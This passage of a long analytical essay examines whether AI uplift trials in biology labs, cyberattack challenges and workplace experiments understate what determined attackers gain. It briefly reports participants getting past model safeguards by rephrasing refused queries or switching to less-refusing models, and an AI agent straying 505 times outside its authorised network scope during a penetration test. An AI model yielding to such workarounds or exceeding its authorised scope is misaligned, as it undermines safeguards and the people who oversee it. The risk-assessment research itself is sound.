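How much that tells us about attackers depends on how far above the floor they would be. Active Site notes that the chance of completing all three core tasks is the product of the chances of completing each. As an invented example, if the three tasks are independent and AI multiplies the chance of success on each by 1.42, it multiplies the chance of completing all three by about 2.9.

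- A novice who succeeds at each task 20% of the time completes all three 0.8% of the time without AI and 2.3% with it. A trial of 153 people could not detect that difference.
- Someone more persistent, who succeeds at each task 60% of the time, goes from 22% to 62%.
- Someone who succeeds at each task 95% of the time already completes all three 86% of the time, so AI can add 14 points at most.

The null result among novices is compatible with a determined attacker being in either of the last two positions. It should not reassure anyone worried about the person at 60%, but it is also not evidence that such a person exists.

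### Bad advice from the models

A lack of hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't supply, may not fully explain the low success rates. In a reanalysis titled *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and RAND, went through participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for molecular cloning, where the AI group did slightly worse than the control group. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied set, which they could do entirely at a computer.

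The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, so most of the failures appeared to come later, during the lab work. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials. Rodriguez and colleagues looked instead at what people used in their last attempt, and found that 27 had used the wrong combination and another four had used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41%) did. The models had often given incorrect advice.

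As a rough calculation, if all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, that would have been about 25 people, or 32% of the group, compared with 18.4% of the control group. The uplift on this task would have been about 14 percentage points instead of −3. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a workable plan may also have been better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say the success rate "could be as high as" 41%.

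They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The trial's figures are therefore likely to be too low for anyone using current models, determined or not. This is a good reason to doubt an old null result, but it doesn't support reading the figures as a minimum for attackers, because that reading is about how participants differ from attackers who have the same AI.

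More accurate AI advice could even weaken the case for treating trial results as a minimum for what attackers gain. Users of a model that is often wrong need persistence to discover its mistakes and try again, so the most determined people may gain the most from it. But if the model is usually right, a casual user gets much of the benefit at the first attempt. Extra effort then adds less for people with AI, while it still helps people without it.

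### Problems solved at a computer

Zhang and colleagues' figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, a gain of roughly 12 percentage points, which made it about 3.4 times as high. This is still a large effect, and much clearer than any in the laboratory trial.

Zhang and colleagues paid ten people without scientific or technical training $28 an hour to answer written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. They paid another 47 people with technical training $50 an hour for longer coding and design tasks, and most of these did one task in one condition. Most of those answering written questions were staff who received no bonus for good answers. Zhang and colleagues mention this as a reason to trust that the control group did not cheat, but it is also a reason to doubt that anybody tried as hard as an attacker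 would.

Only one task had the trial's 13-hour limit. Four of the eight sets of problems allowed an hour and a half per question, and three allowed between four and six hours. Participants recorded their best answer so far every half hour, which shows how uplift changed as they worked. On most sets of problems, the AI group's scores rose with time while the control group's stayed largely flat, so the gap widened. Within this range of a few hours, the uplift measured in a shorter trial would therefore have been a valid minimum for people who worked a little longer.

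This is the best direct evidence from any biology trial that uplift trials set a minimum, but it covers a very short range of effort. Participants gave answers every half hour, so a question with a 90-minute limit yields at most three. They could also stop early if they had made no real progress since their previous report, so the control group's lack of improvement may be partly due to people giving up. And someone with a degree in film or English literature could hardly be expected to learn virology in 90 minutes. One member of the control group described watching a whole video course to understand a piece of software, and thought a single question to a chatbot would have been enough, but an attacker has time for many such courses. In the laboratory trial, where the control group had weeks rather than hours, more than half of its members learned to grow cells without AI.

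The 13-hour task, a virology design problem, was the only one of the eight sets on which AI made no positive difference. The control group scored 0.582 and the AI group 0.534, and the AI group's scores fell slightly with time. Both groups had received the key research paper at the start, which Zhang and colleagues think turned the task from searching the literature into interpreting a paper. If they are right, much of what AI offers on a task like this is finding the right document, and an attacker who would have found the paper anyway would, like these participants, gain little from AI. The comparison is imperfect because the instructions for human participants accidentally left out one required part of the answer and some models refused to help.

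Time limits also affect the comparison with experts. Novices with AI scored 0.413 on the questions about human pathogens, while experts with only the internet scored 0.310. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices had up to 90. The expert scores therefore don't show what a trained and persistent person can do without AI.

### Earlier trials of written plans

The earlier planning trials used models that are long out of date, but their designs still show how time limits and effort affect the result. In 2024, OpenAI gave five written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Participants stopped when they thought they had done enough, typically with almost two of their five hours left, and AI did not save them any measurable time. An attacker who cared about getting the answers right would have used the remaining time to check them, and could have done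 so with or without AI.

On a ten-point scale for accuracy, AI added 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 points for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant. The difference between the groups may have been the effect of safeguards rather than a sign that AI complements expertise. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, whereas the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'.

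Also in 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had teams plan a biological attack with and without AI, and found no statistically significant difference between the plans. OpenAI suggests several reasons why its own results looked more positive, including that its participants worked alone and for a much shorter time. If RAND's longer duration explains the difference, that would be evidence of substitution, since people without AI would have used the extra time to catch up. But the studies also differed in their models, scoring and number of participants, so we can't tell from comparing them whether duration was responsible.

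By 2025 the results had changed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several two-day planning trials, including the one for Claude Opus 4. Participants using Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures (errors that would have made the plan fail). Anthropic attributes the contrast with the RAND study to better models. That explanation is plausible, and it shows that uplift figures go out of date quickly.

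The trial of Claude Opus 4 gave participants two days to plan something that an attacker might work on for a year. The control group averaged 25% and the AI group 63%, so the control group had more room to improve with further work. It might not have improved more, because some of the missing knowledge may be very hard to find without help. But since scores can't exceed 100%, the 38-point uplift could persist only if the control group eventually stalled at 62% or below. An attacker who could reach 80% without AI could gain at most 20 points from using it.

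### Two small laboratory pilots

A trial can also miss uplift because its tasks are too easy. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people, some using a version of Claude and others only the internet. It found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. The laboratory trial also found no significant uplift for all three core tasks, but almost everyone in it failed. A finding of "no significant uplift" can therefore come from tasks that were too easy or too hard, and readers need the control group's success rate to tell which.

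*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that was also a small test of persistence, because participants who failed could try again. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a task lasting about three days, five with ChatGPT and five with only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without completed the task. After a second attempt for those who had failed, the totals were four and three. The gap fell from two people to one, as would be expected if persistence can substitute for AI.

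The pattern disappears when success means producing a confirmed product. Two people with AI and one without had done that after the first attempt, and three and two had after the second, so the gap stayed at one person. With five people in each group, one person is 20 percentage points. Experts also guided participants who were stuck, so the second attempt combined more effort with human advice. We can't tell from the pilot whether persistence narrows the gap, but we could with the same design and a hundred people.

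The same paper gives design advice that creates a problem for treating trial results as a minimum. It recommends tasks that very few people can complete without AI, since otherwise a trial can't detect uplift. Where such a task is hard to find, it suggests adding obstacles such as "limited time, incomplete reagents, or mislabeled samples". This is sensible for testing whether AI can help at all, but obstacles that stop the control group and not the AI group make the measured uplift as large as possible. A determined attacker might overcome some of them by taking longer, so the trial's result could be close to the maximum uplift for that attacker.

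### Help from other people

Blocking email and forum posts may seem to favour the AI group in the laboratory trial, because its members can ask a chatbot anything while the control group can ask nobody. A real attacker without AI might ask a knowledgeable friend or strangers online.

The objection is partly right. Neither group could get human help, so the restriction inflates uplift only if that help would have done more for people without AI. This is likely when a person could give the same help as the chatbot, such as explaining a protocol or suggesting what went wrong, but less likely when the person offers something the chatbot can't, such as demonstrating a technique. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they most needed demonstrations. A skilled adviser might have helped both groups perform well enough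 for AI to make a visible difference.

The block on asking other people for help is realistic for an attacker who works alone and fears discovery, because asking strangers about dangerous work is risky. It is unrealistic for an attacker whose organisation has trained members, so the measured uplift could be about right for the lone attacker but too high for the organisation.

The trial found no uplift on the three core tasks, so the objection that uplift was inflated matters more for the 13.5-point gain in cell culture. A helpful friend might have provided some of that gain without AI.

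Researchers could measure how much a restricted control group inflates uplift by varying access to a human adviser as well as to AI. Four groups would be enough: one with AI, one with an adviser, one with both and one with neither. If AI helped people with an adviser less than people without one, the two would be substitutes, and the difference would be how much the restriction inflates uplift. The closest existing evidence is the 13-hour virology task set by Zhang and colleagues, in which people without AI did just as well as people with it after both groups had received one good paper.

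## Cyberattack trials, and the same challenges given to autonomous agents

In a cyberattack, AI can do the work as well as give advice because everything happens on a computer, whereas in a biology laboratory a person still has to do the work. Cybersecurity trials can therefore show what happens to uplift when a person's own effort stops mattering. RAND gave the same hacking challenges first to people using chatbots and, a few months later, to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves, here by running commands).

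### Eight hours with a chatbot

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people each had eight hours to attempt three attack chains, which are series of linked questions that together make up a complete simulated attack. Some participants were novices, and others had technical skills or some background in cybersecurity. Half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

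Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference in speed was statistically significant, and most of the estimates of uplift for completing a whole chain weren't either.

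The 18-point figure is less precise than it looks. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 novices in each group attempted the easiest chain and 30% of those without AI completed it. The 95% interval around an 18-point difference would then run from about −3 to 39 points. Aguirre and colleagues see only limited evidence that novices gain more than technical people, though they note that other studies have found that AI narrows skill gaps.

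Refusals probably lowered the measured uplift. Half of the participants with AI had at least one query refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. A stubborn attacker would keep rephrasing, which helps only someone who has AI and so increases uplift. Attackers can also switch to a model that refuses less. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading models in cyber ability by less than in 2025, when the gap was 6 to 10 months.

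### Help with getting started

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some mix of foundational skills and motivation to continue, rather than simply making them better at every step. Whether it was skills or motivation matters a great deal for a determined attacker, who is already motivated.

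An invented example shows why. Suppose 20% of novices complete a chain without AI and 38% complete it with AI, an uplift of 18 percentage points. To finish, a novice must continue past the opening questions and solve the rest. The attacker in the last column has the same skills as the novices but always continues.

| What AI changes | Novices who keep going | Share of those who finish | Attacker's uplift |
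|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation only | 40% → 76% | 50% → 50% | 0 points |
| Some of each | 40% → 60% | 50% → 63% | 13 points |
| Skill only | 40% → 40% | 50% → 95% | 45 points |

All three rows produce the same trial result. If AI only kept people from giving up, the attacker gains nothing. If AI only supplied skill, the trial understates his uplift by more than half, because most of the novices quit before the skill could help them. (The example assumes that the people who quit are as able as those who continue. If they are less able, the true figures would be different, but the problem would remain.)

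The skill part might not fully carry over either. Introductory courses and videos teach foundational skills, so an attacker with several months could learn them without AI, and using AI would only save time. An attacker who can't find good teaching, or who learns badly from it, would gain more from AI.

Another possible explanation for the pattern is that few novices reached the later questions. AI would then have had little chance to make a visible difference there, so uplift would look strongest at the start even if AI helped equally at every step.

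Researchers could separate motivation from skill by randomising a large completion bonus as well as AI access. If AI mainly motivates people, the bonus should keep the control group working and shrink the uplift. If AI mainly supplies skill, uplift should stay the same or grow. Giving some of the control group a short beginners' course would show how much of the skill an attacker could get elsewhere. Recording when each person stopped trying would also help. *Conditions of AI Engagement in Learning*, an education experiment registered to start in August 2026, has a similar design, randomising incentives and time among people who can ask an AI for help.

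Motivation still affects the total amount of crime, since some people who would have given up on hacking may now continue. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers, and AI developers to avoid enabling new ones. Onboarding uplift is a reasonable basis for this advice, but not for inferring a minimum gain for attackers who were already committed.

### The same challenges a few months later

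By April 2026, an AI agent could easily solve even the trial's harder chains. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and intervened only to work around hung processes.

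The retest had no novices and no control group, so it measured the agent's own ability rather than how much it improved anyone's performance. One model also saved time by building on what another model had already done to the target. Still, success on every challenge at that price leaves little doubt that the agents could do the tasks.

The cause of the difference is less clear, because the models had improved and agents had also replaced chatbots. The switch to agents could matter a lot. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that ineffective prompting and gaps in people's knowledge often held back teams that used AI in a live hacking competition. Agents write their own prompts and choose their own tools, which removes much of that obstacle. So the 2025 models may already have had some of the ability that appeared in 2026, but the participants couldn't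 draw it out.

The retest supports treating measured uplift as a minimum, though in an odd way. A better model raises what a person can do with AI but doesn't change what they can do without it. Uplift measured with an older model is therefore a valid minimum for the same person's uplift with a newer one, as long as safeguards don't become stricter. On the harder chains that minimum was about zero, which was correct but no help in predicting what people could do with newer models.

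By the time RAND published the trial in May 2026, agents that anyone could buy could already solve everything in it. Such delays are a serious problem because, as Paskov and colleagues point out, uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about releasing models. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, that length would have more than tripled between the start of RAND's trial and its publication. A model's name may not be enough to date a result either, because AISI found that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network that no model had completed before.

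### What is left of uplift when the agent does everything

An agent that does the whole task is the extreme case of substitution. If it succeeds with probability s no matter who is running it, uplift at effort e is

U(e) = s − p(e, 0)

A trial of such an agent gives a maximum, not a minimum, for the uplift of people who work harder than its participants, because the unaided chance of success, p(e, 0), rises with effort. On RAND's harder chains, s was close to 100% and novices' unaided success in eight hours was close to zero, so uplift for those novices would be nearly 100 percentage points. A professional who would succeed 95% of the time unaided could gain at most 5 points. The uplift for a novice who studied for a year would be somewhere between these figures, but RAND's trial can't show where because none of its participants had a year.

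Assisted performance is much simpler because everyone who can install and run the agent succeeds. The trial's figure for success with AI therefore applies to both novices and professionals.

Another pair of studies makes the same comparison with real scores. Basque, Doria and colleagues (*Decompiling the Synergy*, 2026) asked 24 novices and 24 experts to work out what two unfamiliar programs did, a task called reverse engineering. Each person had AI help on one program, chosen at random, and none on the other. With AI, novices' understanding per minute rose by about 98%, to roughly the experts' level. The experts' rate did not change significantly.

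That is a large gain in speed, but it may not mean that novices could eventually understand more. They worked at their own pace and received a $50 gift card whether or not they solved anything. The study's designers thought novices might need two hours per program, but they stopped after about 70 minutes on average, with less than half of the available points.

In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) later gave the two programs to nine models working as agents. Three of them (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3) scored within one point (out of seven) of the ten best human performers on both programs, and were four to seven times faster. The table compares GPT-5.5 Pro, which averaged 6.8 on the first program and 6.0 on the second, with people at different levels.

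| People | First program | Gain if the agent did it for them | Second program | Gain if the agent did it for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 6.7 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Middle 28 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Bottom 10 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 5.3 |

I calculated the gains by subtraction, and they are rough. About half of the human scores on each program came from people who had help from older models, and Doria and colleagues ranked people by their results on these same programs, which exaggerates the spread. But the pattern matches the formula. A trial that recruited people like the bottom ten would find an uplift of about five points, and treating that as a minimum for the top ten would overstate their gain by a factor of at least ten.

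### Tasks the agent can't finish alone

The formula applies only once the agent can do the whole job. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which people had eight hours to find as many security weaknesses as they could in a simulated company network. They matched 40 people into pairs, mainly by experience, and gave one randomly chosen member of each pair Claude Code running an open-weight model from DeepSeek. Everyone received the same 1,000 yuan for taking part.

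Of the participants with AI, 65% got into the internal part of the network, compared with 15% of those without it. The agent working alone for the same length of time did not get in, although it found more weaknesses than the average person without AI. People working with AI got in more often than either people or the agent alone, so more human effort could plausibly increase uplift. Participants who intervened more often or used more of the model's output also tended to score higher, but neither behaviour was randomised, and stronger testers may simply have done more of both.

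Other results from the same trial give less support to the idea that such trials set a minimum. All 40 participants broke into the outer part of the network, so AI could not improve that result. The three people who reached the internal network without AI found weaknesses on an average of 8.0 machines, compared with 7.8 for the thirteen who reached it with AI. AI made a large difference to who got in, but there is no sign that it helped them get further once inside. The highest score in the trial, 158, was achieved without AI, while the best score with AI was 135. An attacker as good as that top scorer might gain very little from AI, though one outstanding tester is weak evidence about others.

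The rules may have hindered the AI group more than the control group. Participants had to stay within an authorised part of the network, and those with AI strayed outside it 505 times, compared with 8 times for those without. About a fifth of all human interventions were meant to restrict or stop the agent. An attacker with no such limits could use that time for something else, which suggests that the trial understates attackers' uplift. Some of those interventions may have stopped the agent from wasting time, in which case an attacker would have made them too.

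Newer models can complete tasks that earlier ones could not. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on a harder simulated network, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two newer models then solved it in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in twelve out of twelve runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

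A single task can therefore pass through three stages as models improve. At first, nobody succeeds with or without AI, and a trial finds no uplift. Later, people succeed if they work with the AI, and uplift may grow with their effort. Once the AI succeeds alone, uplift shrinks as effort grows. RAND's harder chains seem to have gone from the first stage to the last in well under a year, so a trial would have needed good timing to observe the middle stage. Real targets may take longer, because they can have defenders who notice an attack and respond. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include such defenders.

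### Success on one target, or the number of targets

So far uplift has meant a better chance of success on a single task. A criminal may care more about how many targets he can break into, and that number has no fixed maximum, unlike a success rate, which can't exceed 100%.

An expert who always succeeds but needs eight hours per target gains nothing in success rate from an agent that always succeeds in one hour (these figures are also invented). But in 40 hours the expert alone breaks into 5 targets and a single agent breaks into 40, a gain of 35. In 400 hours the gain is 350. AI and effort are therefore complements on this measure, so a 40-hour trial that counted successful attacks would give a valid minimum for someone who kept going for 400 hours. This holds only while vulnerable targets are plentiful and their owners don't respond by fixing the vulnerabilities.

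A contest run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, gives this some support. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that elite teams using AI agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as elite teams without them, while less skilled teams did worse with AI. RAND and Basque and colleagues found the reverse. The contest counted tasks completed over three days, so strong teams could gain by working faster. But teams chose whether to use AI, and only 120 of the 1,078 did. The elite teams among them may have been unusually skilled, either at running agents or in general.

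Spending more on computing power has a similar effect. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, each doubling of computation added roughly the same amount of progress through two simulated attacks, and the gains had not levelled off at the largest budgets tested. Extra computing power for an agent helps only attackers who have one, so a trial with a small AI budget can give a valid minimum for what an otherwise identical attacker with a larger budget would gain. That minimum may not hold if the attacker without AI could spend the same money on hiring a skilled hacker.

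## Workplace experiments: does AI replace effort or add to skill?

Misuse trials rarely vary how hard people work, so they provide little evidence about how uplift changes with effort. Experiments on ordinary work can help, because economists have measured time, skill and output among writers, support agents and programmers, sometimes for thousands of people.

### Writing with ChatGPT in early 2023

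*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an early experiment and concludes that ChatGPT "mostly substitutes for worker effort rather than complementing worker skills". The experiment recruited 444 college-educated professionals in jobs such as marketing and grant writing. Each did two writing tasks designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second. The control group averaged 27 minutes on the second task. The ChatGPT group averaged 10 minutes less, and graders who didn't know who had used AI scored its work 0.45 standard deviations higher.

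In Noy and Zhang's experiment, people didn't spend long editing ChatGPT's output or prompting again, and their essays got no better grades than the raw output, which suggests they added little to it. In the ChatGPT group, 68% reported submitting the first output unedited, and people stopped about three minutes after pasting in a large block of text. Those who continued for longer got no better grades. A larger reward for quality barely changed the results. Some participants earned $1 for each point on a seven-point scale, while others also got $3 for a grade of 6 or 7.

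The later version of the paper is more cautious, and its abstract no longer mentions substitution. Noy and Zhang report that 33% submitted the output unedited and 53% edited it first, though most of the editing was superficial and didn't improve grades. They also speculate that AI will complement workers more strongly in real jobs, where instructions are vaguer and facts need checking.

These findings show that more effort added little for people who had AI. Whether uplift shrinks with effort also depends on how much people without AI improve when they work longer. The experiment barely tested this, since nobody had to spend even two hours on a task. The closest test was a separate group, a fifth of the participants, who had to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task. This cut the control group's usual time by almost half and hardly changed the ChatGPT group's. If the control group had benefited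 much from its extra minutes, the gap in grades should have widened. The gap was 0.33 standard deviations in the later version, slightly smaller than among people who chose their own time, but the estimate is too imprecise to settle the question.

The experiment does show how much the answer depends on the measure. With ChatGPT, people saved about 10 minutes whether their grades on the first task were low or high. Grades rose by one or two points for people who had scored low, but stayed the same for those who had scored high. The average time saving would therefore have been about right for writers of any ability, but the average grade gain would have overstated the benefit to the best ones.

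A larger experiment with a newer model found the same pattern. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to diagnose, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Among heavy users of the assistant, those who spent a long time on the task scored no higher than those who spent little. A ceiling on scores may explain part of this. Among everyone offered the assistant, about 13% of the less educated and 21% of the more educated scored at or near the maximum, and the share was probably higher among heavy users. Participants also chose how long to work, and those who found the task difficult may have taken longer.

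On follow-up questions that everyone answered without AI, the heavy users who had worked longer did much better than those who had rushed (0.73 versus 0.07 standard deviations above a common reference group). People who had worked for a long time with little AI help also did well, so the benefit seems to come from the effort itself. Working harder on a part of a task that AI does well may therefore gain a persistent attacker little on that part, but the attacker may still need that work for a later part where AI can't help.

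### When beginners gain most, and when experts do

Experience is partly accumulated effort, so comparing new and experienced workers gives a rough idea of what more effort would do. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Cruces and colleagues put the gain for novice or lower-skilled agents at roughly 30% to 34%, which would be far too high as a minimum for the company's best agents.

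The assistant was trained on the conversations of successful agents, so it gave beginners much of what experience would have taught them. An attacker who spends a year learning a trade might likewise end up with little left to learn from the AI. The comparison is inexact because the best agents may have had more talent as well as more practice.

Other studies have found that AI helps skilled people more. In an experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs, an AI business mentor improved the results of strong performers, worsened those of weak performers, and had no effect on average. In a university debating competition, the more able debaters gained more from AI. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) tracked AI-written code from 160,097 programmers. According to Cruces and colleagues, the productivity gains went mainly to the experienced programmers.

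The two sets of results seem to differ because of how much judgement the user needs. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, call this the "judgement burden", the expertise it takes to tell good AI output from bad. The Kenyan entrepreneurs asked similar questions and got similar advice, but differed in which advice they acted on. In another experiment, AI helped weaker consultants most on tasks within the model's ability. On a task beyond its ability, consultants with AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) similarly reports that less skilled users gain most on well-defined tasks, while more skilled users gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended.

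This explanation fits the evidence better than a general rule that AI helps beginners or experts, but it is hard to test. In Dang and Nguyen's own study, a tutor checked AI-generated study materials before students saw them, and most of the gain in exam marks came from the weakest students. Dang and Nguyen acknowledge that extra materials might have helped those students most even without the checking.

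Many attacks are complex and open-ended, which favours skilled people as long as the AI makes mistakes that a beginner can't spot. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, for example, wrong advice about materials held novices back. While the AI makes such mistakes, novices' uplift could well be a minimum for someone more capable. That becomes less likely once the AI can check its own work, as the agents that later solved RAND's hacking challenges could by running commands and seeing the results.

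In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with an AI model or with traditional resources. People's ability to get useful answers from the model, and to filter and verify them, predicted how much they gained from AI, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Those who lacked this ability gained little or even did worse. An attacker with months of practice would probably have more of it than a volunteer with a few hours' training. This is the best workplace support for the view that trials set a minimum for what attackers gain, because skill at prompting raises performance with AI but not without it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the experiment didn't randomise this ability and checking answers also draws on general judgement.

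### Programmers who know their own code

AI can also slow people down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). The slowdown was greater on tasks that the programmers knew better, though Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single comparison of this kind.

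When the rules allowed AI, the programmers could choose whether to use it. They used it because they thought it helped, and after the trial they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Attackers might misjudge AI in the same way, so we can't safely assume that they would stop using it if it made them worse off.

Becker and colleagues say the slowdown they found is compatible with large speedups on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and they expected better tools to help. METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see what had changed. Its 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks.

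By then, many programmers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks that way. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One described avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

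The trial therefore missed both the most eager AI users and the tasks on which people expected AI to help most. With AI, returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks and new ones took 4% less, but both intervals included zero. METR (2026) describes its estimate as a likely lower bound on AI's effect on these programmers' productivity.

A reanalysis gives METR's view some support. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI made programmers 12% faster on tasks where they had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% faster on the rest. TFD then roughly adjusted for the missing programmers and tasks, which raised the overall estimate from 6% to 20%. Both steps favour large effects. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a bigger contrast, and assumed that half of the sample was missing, although METR says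 selection affected only a minority of programmers and tasks.

METR's result is a lower bound because of the people and tasks the trial left out, not because attackers are more determined than participants. The same problem could lower the result of a misuse trial if people who depend on AI refuse to join because they might be put in the control group. But people can depend on AI and still be able to work without it. The programmer who avoided 20-hour jobs could presumably have done them. A determined attacker in the same position would finish the job with or without AI, and using AI would save 18 hours.

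### More code, but not much more finished software

Most misuse trials measure a step towards an attack, such as a plan or a completed laboratory task. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the effect of AI at successive steps of software production, using data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared programmers who adopted AI tools with similar programmers a year earlier. After programmers had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, their commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

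The benefit was smaller still when measured by use. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase, and a growing share of them had almost no users.

This wasn't a randomised trial, and people may adopt a new tool just as they become busier. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by studying programmers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI. Their commits rose by about 23% in the long run, far less than with AI agents. So some of the 180% may reflect timing, but probably not most of it.

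The results also break down uplift by how active people already were. The table covers agents that work alongside the programmer, and its last column is the product of the first two.

| Commits per week before adoption | Increase with AI | Extra commits per week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 217% | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 113% | 1.7 |
| 4.2 | 79% | 3.3 |
| 20.7 | 62% | 12.8 |

The least active programmers had the largest percentage increase, but the most active had by far the largest increase in the number of commits. A trial of occasional programmers would therefore set a valid minimum for what very active ones gain if it measured the amount of extra output, but not if it measured the percentage increase. The same would apply to an attacker who wants to hit as many targets as possible, provided that extra activity produces extra successes.

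Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines material from the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that neither input can easily replace the other. If both inputs start at 1, output at the next stage is

y = (0.75x⁻³ + 0.25e⁻³)^(−1/3)

where x is the material from the stage before and e is human effort at this stage. Suppose AI doubles x.

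| | Usual effort at this stage | Twice the usual effort |
|---|---|---|
| Output without AI | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Output with AI | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| Gain from AI | 0.43 | 0.91 |

In a model that Demirer and colleagues fitted to data on autocomplete, doubling the code raises output at the next stage by 43% if effort stays at its usual level, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 59%. Someone who puts in twice the effort gains more than twice as much from the same AI. The numbers are illustrative, because the model is very simplified and fitted only to autocomplete data. But they suggest that AI can replace effort at one stage and make effort at the next more valuable.

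Attacks have stages too, but when the aim is one success, the probabilities of completing each stage multiply. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of producing a workable plan from 30% to 60%, and the novice can carry out a workable plan 10% of the time (all figures here are invented). The 30-point uplift in planning then raises the chance of a successful attack by only 3 points, from 3% to 6%. An attacker who plans no better but can carry out half of all workable plans gains 15 points. If this attacker's persistence also raises the chance of a workable plan to 55% without AI and 65% with it, the gain falls to 5 points. A trial that measured only planning would not distinguish these people, and its 30-point uplift would not be a minimum for any of them.

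### What a wage and a deadline change

Workers usually stop when the job is good enough to be paid for. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, people used much of ChatGPT's help to finish sooner, as the pay scheme encouraged. An attacker would probably spend the saved hours on the next problem. The time savings could therefore carry over to misuse even where the gains in quality do not. But they raise the chance of success only if the attacker was short of time or can use the hours on a part of the attack that is still likely to fail.

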